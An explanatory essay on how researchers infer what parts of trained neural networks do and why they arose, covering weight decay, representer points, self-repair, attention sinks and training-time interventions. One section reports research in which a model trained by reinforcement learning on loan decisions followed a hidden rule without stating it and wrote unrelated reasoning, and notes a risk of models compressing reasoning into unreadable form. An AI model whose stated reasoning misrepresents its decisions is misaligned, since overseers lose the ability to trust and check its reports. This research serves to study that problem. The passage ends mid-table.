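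The bird in Saphra's title, the tawny-flanked prinia, lays eggs with markings unique to each female. European scientists assumed that the markings were camouflage, which was plausible for any single egg. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested instead that they help the prinia spot the eggs of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Some of the evidence for his idea comes from comparing living species. Birds that such parasites favour as hosts lay eggs with markings more distinctive to each female than other birds do. This kind of comparison requires more than one species, though no record of the past. A researcher with a single finished model, like someone who has seen only the prinia, cannot make it.

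### What weight decay adds

In one special case, the finished weights contain much better evidence. Suppose a network trains with weight decay until it reaches a stationary point, where the average update is zero. Weight decay of strength λ amounts to adding a penalty of ½λw² to the loss for each weight w. At a stationary point, the pull of the loss on each weight exactly balances the pull of the penalty:

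slope of the loss = −λw

Now shrink the whole component by a small fraction ε, which changes each weight by −εw. The change in the loss is approximately the sum of each slope times each movement, which is the sum of (−λw) × (−εw). So:

rise in training loss ≈ ελ × (sum of the squared weights)

A component's squared norm, the sum of its squared weights, cannot be negative and is zero only if every weight in the component is zero. Shrinking any component that has nonzero weights must therefore raise the training loss, which means that every nonzero weight persists because of some present benefit.

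A network with one weight provides a check. Let the loss be ½(1 − w)² and λ = 0.1. Minimising the loss alone would give w = 1, but with decay w settles where 1 − w = 0.1w, so w ≈ 0.909. Shrinking this weight by 1 per cent, to 0.9, raises the loss by 0.00087, from 0.00413 to 0.00500. The formula gives a rise of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.826, or 0.00083. The small difference is due to the curvature of the loss.

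The formula, like the gate derivative, is only a local estimate. Setting the weight to zero raises the loss by 0.496, six times what the formula would give with ε = 1.

#### Vestiges and lost origins

Weight decay also limits how long Saphra's imagined vestige could last. Suppose two heads write signals that exactly cancel, and neither does anything else. Ablating one would do damage because the other's signal would no longer be cancelled. But if both shrink in proportion, their signals still cancel and the loss stays the same. By the formula, applied to the pair as a single component, the loss would have to rise. The pair therefore cannot exist at a stationary point, and both heads would have decayed to nothing before training reached one.

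Weight decay could take a long time to shrink an otherwise idle weight. It multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With a learning rate η of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the weight takes about 23,000 steps to halve. In a run as long as pythia-1b's 143,000 steps, it would halve about six times, or fewer if the learning rate fell during training, as it usually does.

Weight decay makes present benefits easier to infer, but it can also erase evidence of how a part began. In the two-weight network without decay, the difference between the weights stays constant when they train together, so it preserves some information about where they started. With decay, the difference shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ at every step. With λ = 0.1, both weights end at about 0.476 wherever they started.

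The frozen weight, however, becomes detectable. If w₁ stays at 0.5 while w₂ trains with decay, w₂ settles at about 0.455. The slope of the loss on w₁ is then about −0.045, but a trained weight of 0.5 would need a slope of −0.05. Someone who knew the loss and the decay rate could notice the mismatch and infer that training had not set w₁. If the developer had frozen the weight at the balance point of 0.476, there would be no mismatch, and the original argument would apply again. If a weight passes this test, training would hold it where it is, which is strong evidence, but not proof, that training did hold it there.

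### Which examples hold a weight in place

The balance at a stationary point also shows where the benefit comes from. The slope of the loss is an average over the training examples, so rearranging the equation gives each weight as a sum of contributions from individual examples:

w = −(1/λ) × average over examples of the slope of the loss on that example

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for a network's last layer and used it to explain predictions. Let fᵢ be the list of activations that enter the last layer on training example i, and let n be the number of examples. The last layer's weights are then:

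W = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + αₙfₙ

αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) × slope of the loss on example i with respect to the layer's output

The 2 is there because Yeh and colleagues use a penalty of λw² instead of ½λw². In the one-weight network, their λ would be 0.05, so 2λ is 0.1. The slope is −0.0909, so α is 0.0909 ÷ 0.1 = 0.909, which is again the weight.

For a new input with activations f, the layer's output is the sum over training examples of αᵢ times the similarity between fᵢ and f. This similarity is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Each training example therefore raises or lowers the prediction by a definite amount. Yeh and colleagues call the examples that matter most representer points.

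In one of their cases, an image classifier mistook an antelope for a deer. Many of the training images that counted most strongly against "antelope" showed an antelope alongside another animal and were labelled as the other animal. An ablation might have found the units responsible for this mistake, but it would not have revealed the misleading labels.

They also tested whether the method could find wrong labels. They trained a classifier to tell cars from horses after flipping 40 per cent of the labels, which reduced its accuracy on new images to 55 per cent. When they checked the examples with the largest contributions first, they found about as many wrong labels as with influence functions, an established method that estimates how each training example affects the loss.

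If pythia-1b were at a stationary point, a researcher with its training text could apply the general equation to the agreement circuit, dividing the weights of head L13 H7 by sentence to see how much of each weight came from sentences in which a verb had to agree with a distant subject. The result would be much closer to a claim about what training favoured than the usual ablation result is. But like loss-change allocation for single examples, this method would still assign the benefit to sentences rather than to effects.

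The contributions also describe the final balance, so they can leave out examples that mattered earlier. When a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the slope for that answer is a fiftieth of what it was at a probability of 0.5. An example that did much to build a weight may therefore do little to maintain it at the end of training.

### How often the conditions are met

Large models are rarely trained to a stationary point. Alkhatib and colleagues note that the usual training methods reach one only approximately in deep networks. If the slopes have not settled, an extra term appears in the formula:

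rise in training loss ≈ ε × (λ × sum of squared weights − sum of each weight × its leftover slope)

The leftover slope is the part that the decay does not balance. Since λ is small, even a modest leftover slope can outweigh the first term, in which case shrinking the component might lower the loss.

Yeh and colleagues found that ordinary training did not bring their networks close enough, so they finished with a more precise optimiser, which they could apply to the last layer alone. For a network someone else had trained, they fitted a new last layer to reproduce the old one's outputs. This took less than a minute on a standard image classifier, and the outputs matched almost perfectly. But the decomposition then describes the new layer, which was trained on the old network's outputs instead of the original labels. It therefore explains the network's predictions well but is a poor guide to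 how the original weights arose.

The refined versions of gradient descent commonly used to train large networks rescale the slopes, so the simple formula no longer gives the size of the benefit, although it usually still gives the direction. Many large networks also rescale some activations to a standard size before using them. If a component's output goes straight into such a step, shrinking the component's weights has no effect on the loss. Nothing then balances weight decay, and those weights have no stationary point other than zero.

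Applying the result also requires knowing the training loss, and checking it requires the training data or a good sample. Language models are typically trained in several stages with different losses. A short final stage may leave most weights close to where an earlier stage put them, so that they are not in balance for either loss. A researcher who tested them against the wrong loss could mistake a useful weight for an idle one.

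Even when every condition is met, a finished model reveals only a recent benefit. This is enough for the modern-history version of the selected-effect theory, provided that weight decay and gradient descent together count as selection, but it does not show how the component began. If a head first grew because it helped with one task and later proved useful for another, the weights at the stationary point would reflect only the benefits that keep them there now.

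## Trained parts whose present role and history differ

Several well-studied features of trained models seem to do one thing now but to have arisen for a different reason. Experiments usually establish the present role fairly well, but the history is often partly conjecture, even where researchers had checkpoints or could train new networks to test it.

### Written reasoning in a loan task

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The online essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that when reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, much of this reasoning may be a vestige, a leftover that no longer does anything for the model. On this view, the vestigial reasoning does not survive training because it leads to better answers.

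The essay's main evidence is a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a simple hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The model learned to follow the rule without stating it, and wrote irrelevant reasoning instead. At the essay author's request, Arditi then forced the trained model to give its recommendation before writing any reasoning. Accuracy here means how often the recommendation matched the hidden rule.

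| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first, then the recommendation | 99.5% |
| Recommendation at once, with the original instructions to reason first | 73.6% |
| Recommendation at once, with instructions that ask only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

In this experiment, Arditi removed the model's written reasoning, which is normally part of its input when it produces the recommendation, but did not edit any weights or activations. The result therefore cannot show which circuit makes the decision.

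If approvals and rejections were equally common, guessing would score 50 per cent, and the model would have kept between 48 and 63 per cent of its advantage over guessing when it wrote no reasoning. The essay's author concludes that the model can mostly do the task internally, and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format, since training had never required an answer without reasoning. Switching between the two sets of instructions recovered 7.7 points on its own, which gives this some support.

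Another possible explanation for the remaining 18.2 points is that the reasoning helped with some applications. For example, a footnote to the essay mentions that the model might write some remark whenever an applicant is Canadian, then use it as a marker when it decides. A better test, much like resample ablation, would be to swap in reasoning that the model wrote for a different application, because this would change the information but keep the format familiar.

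*CRoS* (2026) describes a related problem with tests that cut reasoning short. Cutting removes information along with the reasoning process, so a changed answer does not show which loss mattered. When researchers rewarded models for reasoning that passed such tests, the models tended to put less useful information into their reasoning.

#### How useless text could spread

According to the essay, useless reasoning can spread in the same way as polite openings that happen to accompany correct answers. Suppose half of a model's responses mention the applicant's job. Those responses are right 60 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, for an average of 55. By the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, the average change in the score for mentioning the job is:

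η × 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.55) = 0.025η

Once the model is almost always right with or without the remark, the difference in reward disappears, so training stops reinforcing the remark but does not suppress it. This happens whether the remark improved the answers or merely tended to accompany good ones.

Arditi and colleagues' results with other hidden rules fit this account. Training tended to make the model mention an attribute more often if using it initially correlated with correct answers, and less often if using it correlated with mistakes. For example, under a rule that approves only applicants with a negative net income, a model that discusses income will usually favour the wrong applicants, so training makes it more likely to discuss something else.

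The essay's account covers both reasoning that once helped the model but later became unnecessary, which would be a vestige, and reasoning that only ever accompanied good answers, which would be a by-product. Making the model answer without reasoning at a series of training checkpoints could help distinguish them. If accuracy without reasoning was at first far below accuracy with it and later caught up, the reasoning was probably useful once. If the two rose together, the reasoning probably never helped.

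Another useful comparison is a model that never learns to reason on the task. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model they trained on 40 tasks with rewards only for correct answers. To measure how much the reasoning mattered, they cut it off at each successive token and averaged the resulting changes in the probability of the final answer. By this measure, the reasoning became less important during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. Its importance rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

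They also trained the model to answer directly. This produced similar or better accuracy on tasks where the reasoning had ended up unimportant and too vague for another model to recover the answer from it. The model could therefore have learned those tasks without reasoning, which makes it more likely that the reasoning arose as a by-product of training. It may still have helped early in the run that included it.

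#### What a length penalty would change

One commenter on the essay doubted that useless reasoning would survive if training penalised length and otherwise rewarded only the outcome, and if the test inputs resembled the training inputs. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, and expected the loan model to end up writing no reasoning.

A length penalty would do for text roughly what weight decay does for weights. It would penalize useless text, so any reasoning that survived a long training run would be more likely to have some present use. The author nevertheless advises against such a penalty because it might teach a model to pack its reasoning into fewer tokens in a form that people cannot read. The author adds that useless reasoning can be informative, as fossils are, because it may preserve what the model would once have considered.

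### Heads that compensate for an ablation

Ablating an attention head can do surprisingly little harm because other heads compensate. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported an early example in GPT-2-small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For example, if John and Mary go shopping and Mary then hands a drink to someone, the next word should be "John". The heads mainly responsible, which the researchers called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, others that normally do not copy the name began to do so.

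*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that, in the intact model, the own output of one of these backup heads raised the score of the right name relative to the wrong one by only 0.07. After the name movers were removed, the increase was 0.21.

#### Whether dropout selected for backups

An engineer who installs a spare pump does so in case the main one fails. Training could favour spare heads for a similar reason if it used dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. Dropout is in effect random ablation during training. In a simplified version that removes a whole head with probability q, the average training loss is:

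(1 − q) × loss with the head + q × loss without the head

A backup lowers the second loss, so gradient descent would favour it, more strongly as q increases. Without dropout, q is zero and the second term disappears. Compensating for an ablated head then has no effect on the training loss, so training cannot have selected the backup for that. Ordinary dropout removes scattered activations rather than whole heads, so the effect is probably weaker than in this simplified version.

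McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers partly compensated for an ablated attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without any form of dropout. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer. Some later layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less.

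*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports partial compensation for many of the later attention heads in pythia-1b, measured on a million tokens of the model's training data. It reports similar results in other model families. The Pythia models were also trained without dropout.

Dropout is therefore not necessary for this compensation, which researchers call self-repair. It may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2-small, whose developers used it. Training two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without, would show how much difference it makes.

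#### Copy suppression

Part of the self-repair in GPT-2-small can be explained without selection for repair. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head L10 H7, which lowers a word's score when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" in the text and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

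To measure how much of the head's effect comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. On ordinary web text, this preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. They also sampled from the cases where removing the head raised the loss most, and about 80 per cent of the sample involved copy suppression.

In the names task, the right answer is a copy, so L10 H7 lowers its score. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the score of "John" and L10 H7 subtracts 1, for a total of 2. If a researcher disables the name movers, L10 H7 has no predicted copy to suppress, and the total falls to 0. The ablation shows a drop of 2, although the name movers contributed 3. L10 H7 and a similar head, L11 H10, accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured after ablating the name movers.

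This share of the repair is a side effect of what these heads normally do, much as the heart's thump is a side effect of its pumping. Copy suppression lowers the model's loss on ordinary text, which is a plausible reason for training to favour it. The heads would compensate for missing name movers even if name movers had never gone missing during training.

The backup name movers attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, and more when they are not. This could also be useful in an intact model, if the name movers sometimes miss a name in ordinary text and a backup then supplies it. Showing that training selected the backups for this would require finding such cases in the training text and checking whether the backups, as they formed, lowered the loss on those cases.

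Even the history of L10 H7 is unsettled. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories about why such heads form, which they call speculative:

- The heads may prevent overconfidence, since confident mistakes are costly. Removing L10 H7's direct effect changed GPT-2-small from overconfident to underconfident, but the researchers note that this could be incidental.
- They may correct a crude habit of repeating earlier words, which other heads learn first. Checkpoints could show whether copying and suppression appear together.
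- They may offset a quirk of models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, which encourages such models to repeat the current token.

The quirk cannot be the whole explanation, because copy suppression also occurs in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices. It is weaker there, but these models also lack dropout, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

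### Neurons that matter early in training

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond much more strongly to one category of image than to others, such as a neuron for Labradors. Researchers measure this class selectivity with an index:

selectivity = (a − b) ÷ (a + b)

Here a is the neuron's average activation for the category that activates it most, and b is its average for the rest. A neuron that averages 3 for Labradors and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The maximum is 1, for a neuron that responds to only one category.

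Ari Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that ablating class-selective neurons in trained classifiers often does little harm, although these neurons are easy to interpret and had seemed a good place to look for how a network recognises things. Matthew Leavitt and Morcos then intervened in training itself, by adding a term to the loss that discouraged or encouraged selectivity. Discouraging selectivity had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it, while encouraging selectivity made the networks worse (Meta AI, 2020). Meta AI compared selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but does not propel it. Why networks learn selectivity at all remained an open question.

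Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, focused on the first few epochs, or passes through the training images. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for 90 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply in the first epoch and fell over the next few. Ablating the most selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later, though this was less clear in one of the three groups of layers. Even in the early epochs, ablating neurons at random did more damage than ablating the most selective ones.

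Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times in training. A strong penalty from the beginning lowered accuracy for the rest of training. The same penalty made little difference if it began after one epoch or more. They conclude that selective neurons in these layers of a finished network are vestiges of a brief period in which learning depended on them. They suggest that the network is close to linear at first, so selective neurons in early layers can give later layers a crude shortcut to the right category.

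The penalty experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. The strongest penalty was 20 times the average selectivity, so it could be as large as 20, while a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 categories has a loss of about 6.9. At the very start, training may therefore have mainly kept selectivity low, and the network may have learned the task badly for that reason. When the penalty was one-twentieth as strong, starting it immediately or after five epochs made little difference. When the researchers lifted a penalty after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over another 20 or more epochs. Early selectivity seems to speed up learning, but a network can apparently learn without it. An equally strong early penalty on an unrelated property would show how much of the harm came from losing selectivity in particular.

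Even if early selectivity helps later learning, that benefit doesn't explain why it arose. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the current step, so a benefit in epoch 30 cannot influence an update in epoch 1. If these neurons have a selected-effect function, it would be something that lowered the loss at the time, such as providing the shortcut. Loss-change allocation over the first epoch could test this by measuring whether the growth of selective neurons itself lowered the loss.

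Some selective neurons still matter in finished models. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) ablated groups of neurons, sorted by selectivity and average activity, in four finished image classifiers. The groups that were both highly selective and highly active mattered most. Removing such a group from one layer of AlexNet lowered the correct answer, "bookcase", by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. Ranadive and colleagues likewise found that selective neurons in ResNet-50's last group of layers mattered throughout training. Their vestige account applies at most to some of the selective neurons in earlier layers.

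### Attention to the first token

Many attention heads in language models give most of their weight to the first token, even when it is irrelevant to what comes next. This token is often just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call a token that attracts attention in this way an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start marker on a typical prompt.

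Removing the sink can make a model's predictions much worse. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Xiao and colleagues, who let a model keep only the most recent tokens in memory to save computation. Its predictions deteriorated sharply as soon as the first few tokens dropped out, and recovered when the researchers kept four of them permanently. When Barbero and colleagues removed the start marker from the input of a small model that had always trained with it as the first token, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

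However, a comparable model trained without a fixed marker learned equally well, reaching a loss of 2.70, and used whatever token came first as its sink. The marker is therefore not essential, although the ablation shows that the first model had come to depend on it.

#### How a head does nothing

The weights an attention head gives to tokens have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute cannot ignore every token. It can come close by giving nearly all its weight to a token whose v, the list of numbers the head takes from that position, is very small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first token's v is much smaller than those of other tokens. If a head gives 95 per cent of its weight to a first token whose v has length 0.1, and the rest to tokens whose v's have length 5, its output has a length of at most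 0.345, compared with up to 5 if it gave the first token no weight.

Barbero and colleagues describe an attention head in Gemma 7B, another language model, that attends to the previous token and produces a large output only when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head attends to the start marker and adds almost nothing.

#### The over-mixing explanation

Barbero and colleagues think it is useful for some attention heads to do nothing, because attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens' representations alike. In a simple model, each layer reduces the difference between two tokens by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 10 per cent, less than two millionths of the difference remains after the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 28 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Real transformers have other ways of preserving differences, but switching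 off some heads would help.

The evidence comes partly from a test on Gemma 7B. Changing one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", affected other tokens' representations much more when the start marker was missing. The researchers also predicted that larger models and models trained on longer texts would have more sinks. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46 per cent of heads gave the start marker at least 80 per cent of their attention on average, compared with 78 per cent of heads in the 405B model. Small models that the researchers trained on stretches of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer stretches developed many.

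The argument that sinks must do something important, because they are widespread and nobody designed them, is less convincing. The spaces between the arches of a dome are widespread too, because any dome set on arches has to have them. The comparisons between models are better evidence, since they test a specific prediction about when sinks should appear.

#### The constraint on attention

On the rival view, sinks are an artefact of forcing attention weights to add up to one. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that this constraint can make a sink unavoidable. In the task studied, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker, at one position marked by a trigger, and zero at every other position. For a one-layer model with standard attention, as the worst error approaches zero, the weight on the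 first token must approach one at every position where the model should output zero.

The proof relies on a conflict between the two parts of the task. If ordinary tokens received much weight away from the trigger, their v's would have to be close to zero to keep the output there at zero, and the model would then have almost nothing to average at the trigger. Ran-Milo also proves that a form of attention whose weights need not add up to one can do the task perfectly without a sink. Networks trained on the task behaved consistently with the proofs.

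This shows what a model must do if its heads need to switch off. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch under different conditions to find out whether that need produces the sinks in language models. The results below include perplexity, a measure of prediction error that rises with the loss.

| Condition | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
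|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Gate that responds to current activations | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Gate with a fixed setting | 42.2% | 10.1 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Loss counted only from position 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

A gate scales down a head's output directly. When the gate's scaling depended on the current text, sinks almost disappeared and predictions were as good as before, so Sun and colleagues call sinks a "learned workaround" for the lack of such a gate. This result also fits the over-mixing view, because a gate can limit mixing.

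The results on text length are harder to reconcile with the idea that sinks exist to prevent over-mixing. Models trained to predict only tokens that come late in long texts had far fewer sinks, even though on this account they should need them most. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text when a model must also handle short contexts. They found that sinks were common, at 42.1 per cent, in a model trained on contexts of at most 256 tokens, though this model was nearly 60 times larger than Barbero and colleagues' small models. The models trained only on late positions may have limited mixing in some other way.

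Other recent experiments suggest that not every gate can replace a sink. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes several 124-million-parameter models, some with an extra "phantom" position that heads could attend to instead of a real token. In those models, the sink moved to the phantom position. Two models with only a gate kept their sink on the first token.

#### One pattern, two roles

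Attention sinks may not all do the same thing. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. In one kind, the sink's value vector is close to zero and the head does nothing. In the other, the value vector has an ordinary size and the head broadcasts the same information to every position.

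The researchers confirmed the difference by intervening. Setting the v of a do-nothing sink to zero had little effect, but giving it an ordinary value was disruptive. Removing the contribution of broadcasting sinks did affect the network. Adding gates to the design eliminated all detectable do-nothing sinks and increased the number of broadcasting ones, so a total count of sinks before and after such a change could hide a fall in one type and a rise in the other. Researchers who study language models disagree along similar lines, with some treating the first token as an empty target and others as a place where the model stores information for later.

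By-product and adaptation partly overlap as explanations of the do-nothing sinks. The constraint on attention comes with the architecture, but a sink also needs particular learned weights, which only some heads have. Those weights probably grew because letting a head switch off lowered the loss, which would make the sink an adaptation to the constraint.

It remains unclear which benefit of switching off made sinks grow. Barbero and colleagues' small models started training without sinks and gradually acquired them, so their checkpoints could help settle the question. If sinks grew because they prevented over-mixing, their growth should have lowered the loss mainly on tokens late in long texts. If they grew because they help heads concentrate on nearby words, it should have lowered the loss on early tokens as well.

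## Experiments that intervene during training

Checkpoints can show that a head and an ability appeared together, but finding out whether one depended on the other requires changing the training run. Saphra makes this point in The Gradient with the example of antibiotic resistance. Biologists who study it expose bacteria to a drug instead of waiting for a natural experiment.

Saphra also doubts how much ablating a finished model can show. Part of the worry is spoofing, in which an ablation creates conditions that did not occur in training and the network may behave erratically as a result. She told Quanta Magazine that if a model becomes bad at French when someone shuts off a neuron, the neuron may simply interact strongly with the rest of the model.

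### Six kinds of evidence

In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra sorts evidence into six kinds. Researchers can observe something, look for a correlation across many cases, or run an experiment, and they can do each of these with a finished product or with its development. Her examples cover five of the six kinds, using the prinia's egg markings and a set of attention heads in BERT that follow grammatical relations.

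| Evidence | Prinia's egg markings | Grammatical attention in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, finished | The markings look like camouflage | Some heads attend to grammatically related words |
| Correlation, finished | Parasites' favourite hosts have more individual markings | Models with more of this attention are no better at grammar |
| Experiment, finished | No example | Removing these heads does more damage than removing others |
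| Observation, development | Eggs are more elaborate on continents with a longer history of parasites | The attention appears just before grammatical skill |
| Experiment, development | Hosts that spread to islands without parasites gradually lose their markings | Suppressing the attention during training harms grammar |

The prinia's column has no entry for an ablation. An ornithologist could add one by putting eggs with the wrong markings in a prinia's nest and seeing whether the bird throws them out. That would show what the markings do for prinias today, but the markings might still have first evolved as camouflage.

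The island evidence bears more directly on selection. Birds on these islands can still lay marked eggs, but the markings no longer protect against parasites and fade over generations. Selection by parasites had probably been maintaining the markings. An island may also have different predators or an unusual group of founding birds, so the ideal comparison would be a similar island with parasites.

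Checkpoint studies observe how networks develop during training. Many of them concern induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A later appears again, an induction head attends back to B and makes B more probable as the next token. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads formed within a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) cites later checkpoint studies by Tigges and colleagues on induction heads and by Ge and colleagues on other components. None of these observations can rule out a common cause of both the heads and the improvement.

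### Suppressing grammatical attention

BERT learns by predicting hidden tokens from the words on both sides. For *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Saphra and colleagues trained a version with 15 per cent of the tokens hidden. Some attention heads in such models specialise in one grammatical relation. When the model predicts the hidden verb in a sentence about a bird that builds nests, one head attends most to "bird" and another to "nests".

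To score this habit, the researchers took the word each head attended to most as a guess about which word another word depends on grammatically. They picked the best head for each grammatical relation and counted its correct guesses. They measured grammatical skill with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". A model passes a pair if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

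Across 25 finished models that differed only in their random seeds, the attention score did not correlate significantly with the loss or grammatical skill. Saphra points out that random seeds may not vary the attention enough to reveal a connection.

Checkpoints from three new runs gave more encouraging results. The attention score rose sharply about 20,000 steps into training, as the loss began to fall steeply. Grammatical skill jumped once the attention score had levelled off.

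#### The penalty

To test whether the attention mattered, the researchers added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of γ(i, j)

γ(i, j) = strongest attention from word i to word j + strongest attention from j to i

The sum covers every pair of words in which one depends grammatically on the other, and "strongest" means the highest value in any head. A positive λ suppresses this attention and a negative λ promotes it. Suppose the strongest attention from a verb to its object is 0.8 and the strongest from the object to the verb is 0.6. With λ at 0.001, this pair adds 0.0014 to the loss. A passage with 400 such pairs would add 0.56, which is substantial compared with a prediction loss of about 2.

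After 100,000 steps the models compared as follows:

| Training | Prediction loss | Grammar test | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Attention promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Attention suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Attention suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Models with the attention suppressed throughout training never showed the spike in attention or the jump in grammar. They still scored 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the ordinary models. By 300,000 steps the gap had widened, to 62 per cent for the suppressed models and 75 per cent for the ordinary ones. The researchers call the attention necessary for grammatical ability, but accept that the suppressed models eventually found other ways to handle some grammar.

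#### A brief suppression helps

Suppressing the attention for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the model. Once the researchers removed the penalty, the spike came earlier and was larger than in ordinary training. The benefit had disappeared by 300,000 steps, when both kinds of model had a loss of 1.55.

Saphra and colleagues suggest that grammatical attention competes with another strategy. When they used a penalty to suppress grammatical attention, the loss began to fall sharply at about 6,000 steps, earlier than usual. Around then, the model became better at predicting words from long stretches of context, and its attention depended less on how close the words were. Models did worst if they lifted the penalty during this change. If they lifted it later, the spike in grammatical attention never occurred.

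#### What the grammatical heads grew for

It is doubtful that these heads grew because they improved the grammar that the test measures, since most of their growth in ordinary training came before the jump in grammatical skill. Gradient descent responds only to the current slope of the loss, so the heads must have been lowering the loss in some other way as they grew. One candidate is predicting words from short phrases, which improved abruptly when the attention did. The later improvement in grammar would then be a case of co-option.

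A test that counts only right and wrong answers might hide an earlier, gradual improvement, so the researchers repeated the comparison with graded scores. The abrupt changes remained. Loss-change allocation for single examples could test the phrase hypothesis by showing which sentences' loss fell as the heads grew.

### Training with a single induction head

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a small transformer with two layers of attention heads. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The network had to give the repeated character's label. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the network could not memorise them and had to look back at the character's first appearance.

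For a while the network was right half the time, because it had learned only to choose one of the two labels in its context. Then the loss fell suddenly as induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent.

All eight heads in that layer behaved somewhat like induction heads. Ablating the strongest, Head 3, from the finished network lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent, and ablating any other single head had almost no effect. But when the researchers ablated all seven heads other than Head 3, the network still got about 98 per cent right. Someone who ablated the heads one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered much. Singh and colleagues had trained the network without dropout, so this is another case of redundancy arising without it.

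The researchers then trained new networks from the same random starting weights with only one second-layer head active from the beginning. The network learned the task almost perfectly whichever head they chose, but the sudden improvement came later than in the full network.

Having several heads therefore makes learning faster, although one is enough. This extra speed does not explain why training favoured the other heads, because gradient descent does not compare fast runs with slow ones. Each head presumably grew because strengthening it lowered the loss at the time.

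Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone, which may be why it became the strongest in the full network. But individual learning speed does not fully explain the order in which the heads emerged. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network, yet it was the third slowest when trained alone. The presence of Head 3 may have helped it.

The first layer also changed its role. Early in training, its heads helped lower the loss by affecting the output directly. By the end, cutting this direct path reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The heads were still essential because they supplied information that the induction heads needed. Ablating a first-layer head entirely in the finished network would reveal only its later role.

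### Clamping parts of a circuit

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in the layer below, which records at each position the token that came just before. The induction head uses this record to find the position after an earlier copy of the current token, then copies the token at that position to the output.

Singh and colleagues wanted to know why this circuit appears so suddenly. From the first step of training, they clamped selected activations, holding them at the values a working circuit would produce, while the rest of the network learned. Unlike ablation, which removes a part's contribution, clamping in this experiment supplied it.

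A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why this is informative. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, and works properly when their product is 1:

L = ½(1 − abc)²

slope on a = −(1 − abc) × bc

If b and c are small, improving a hardly lowers the loss. With all three starting at 0.1, the slope on a depends heavily on what the experimenter clamps:

| Clamped at 1 | Size of the slope on a |
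|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 |
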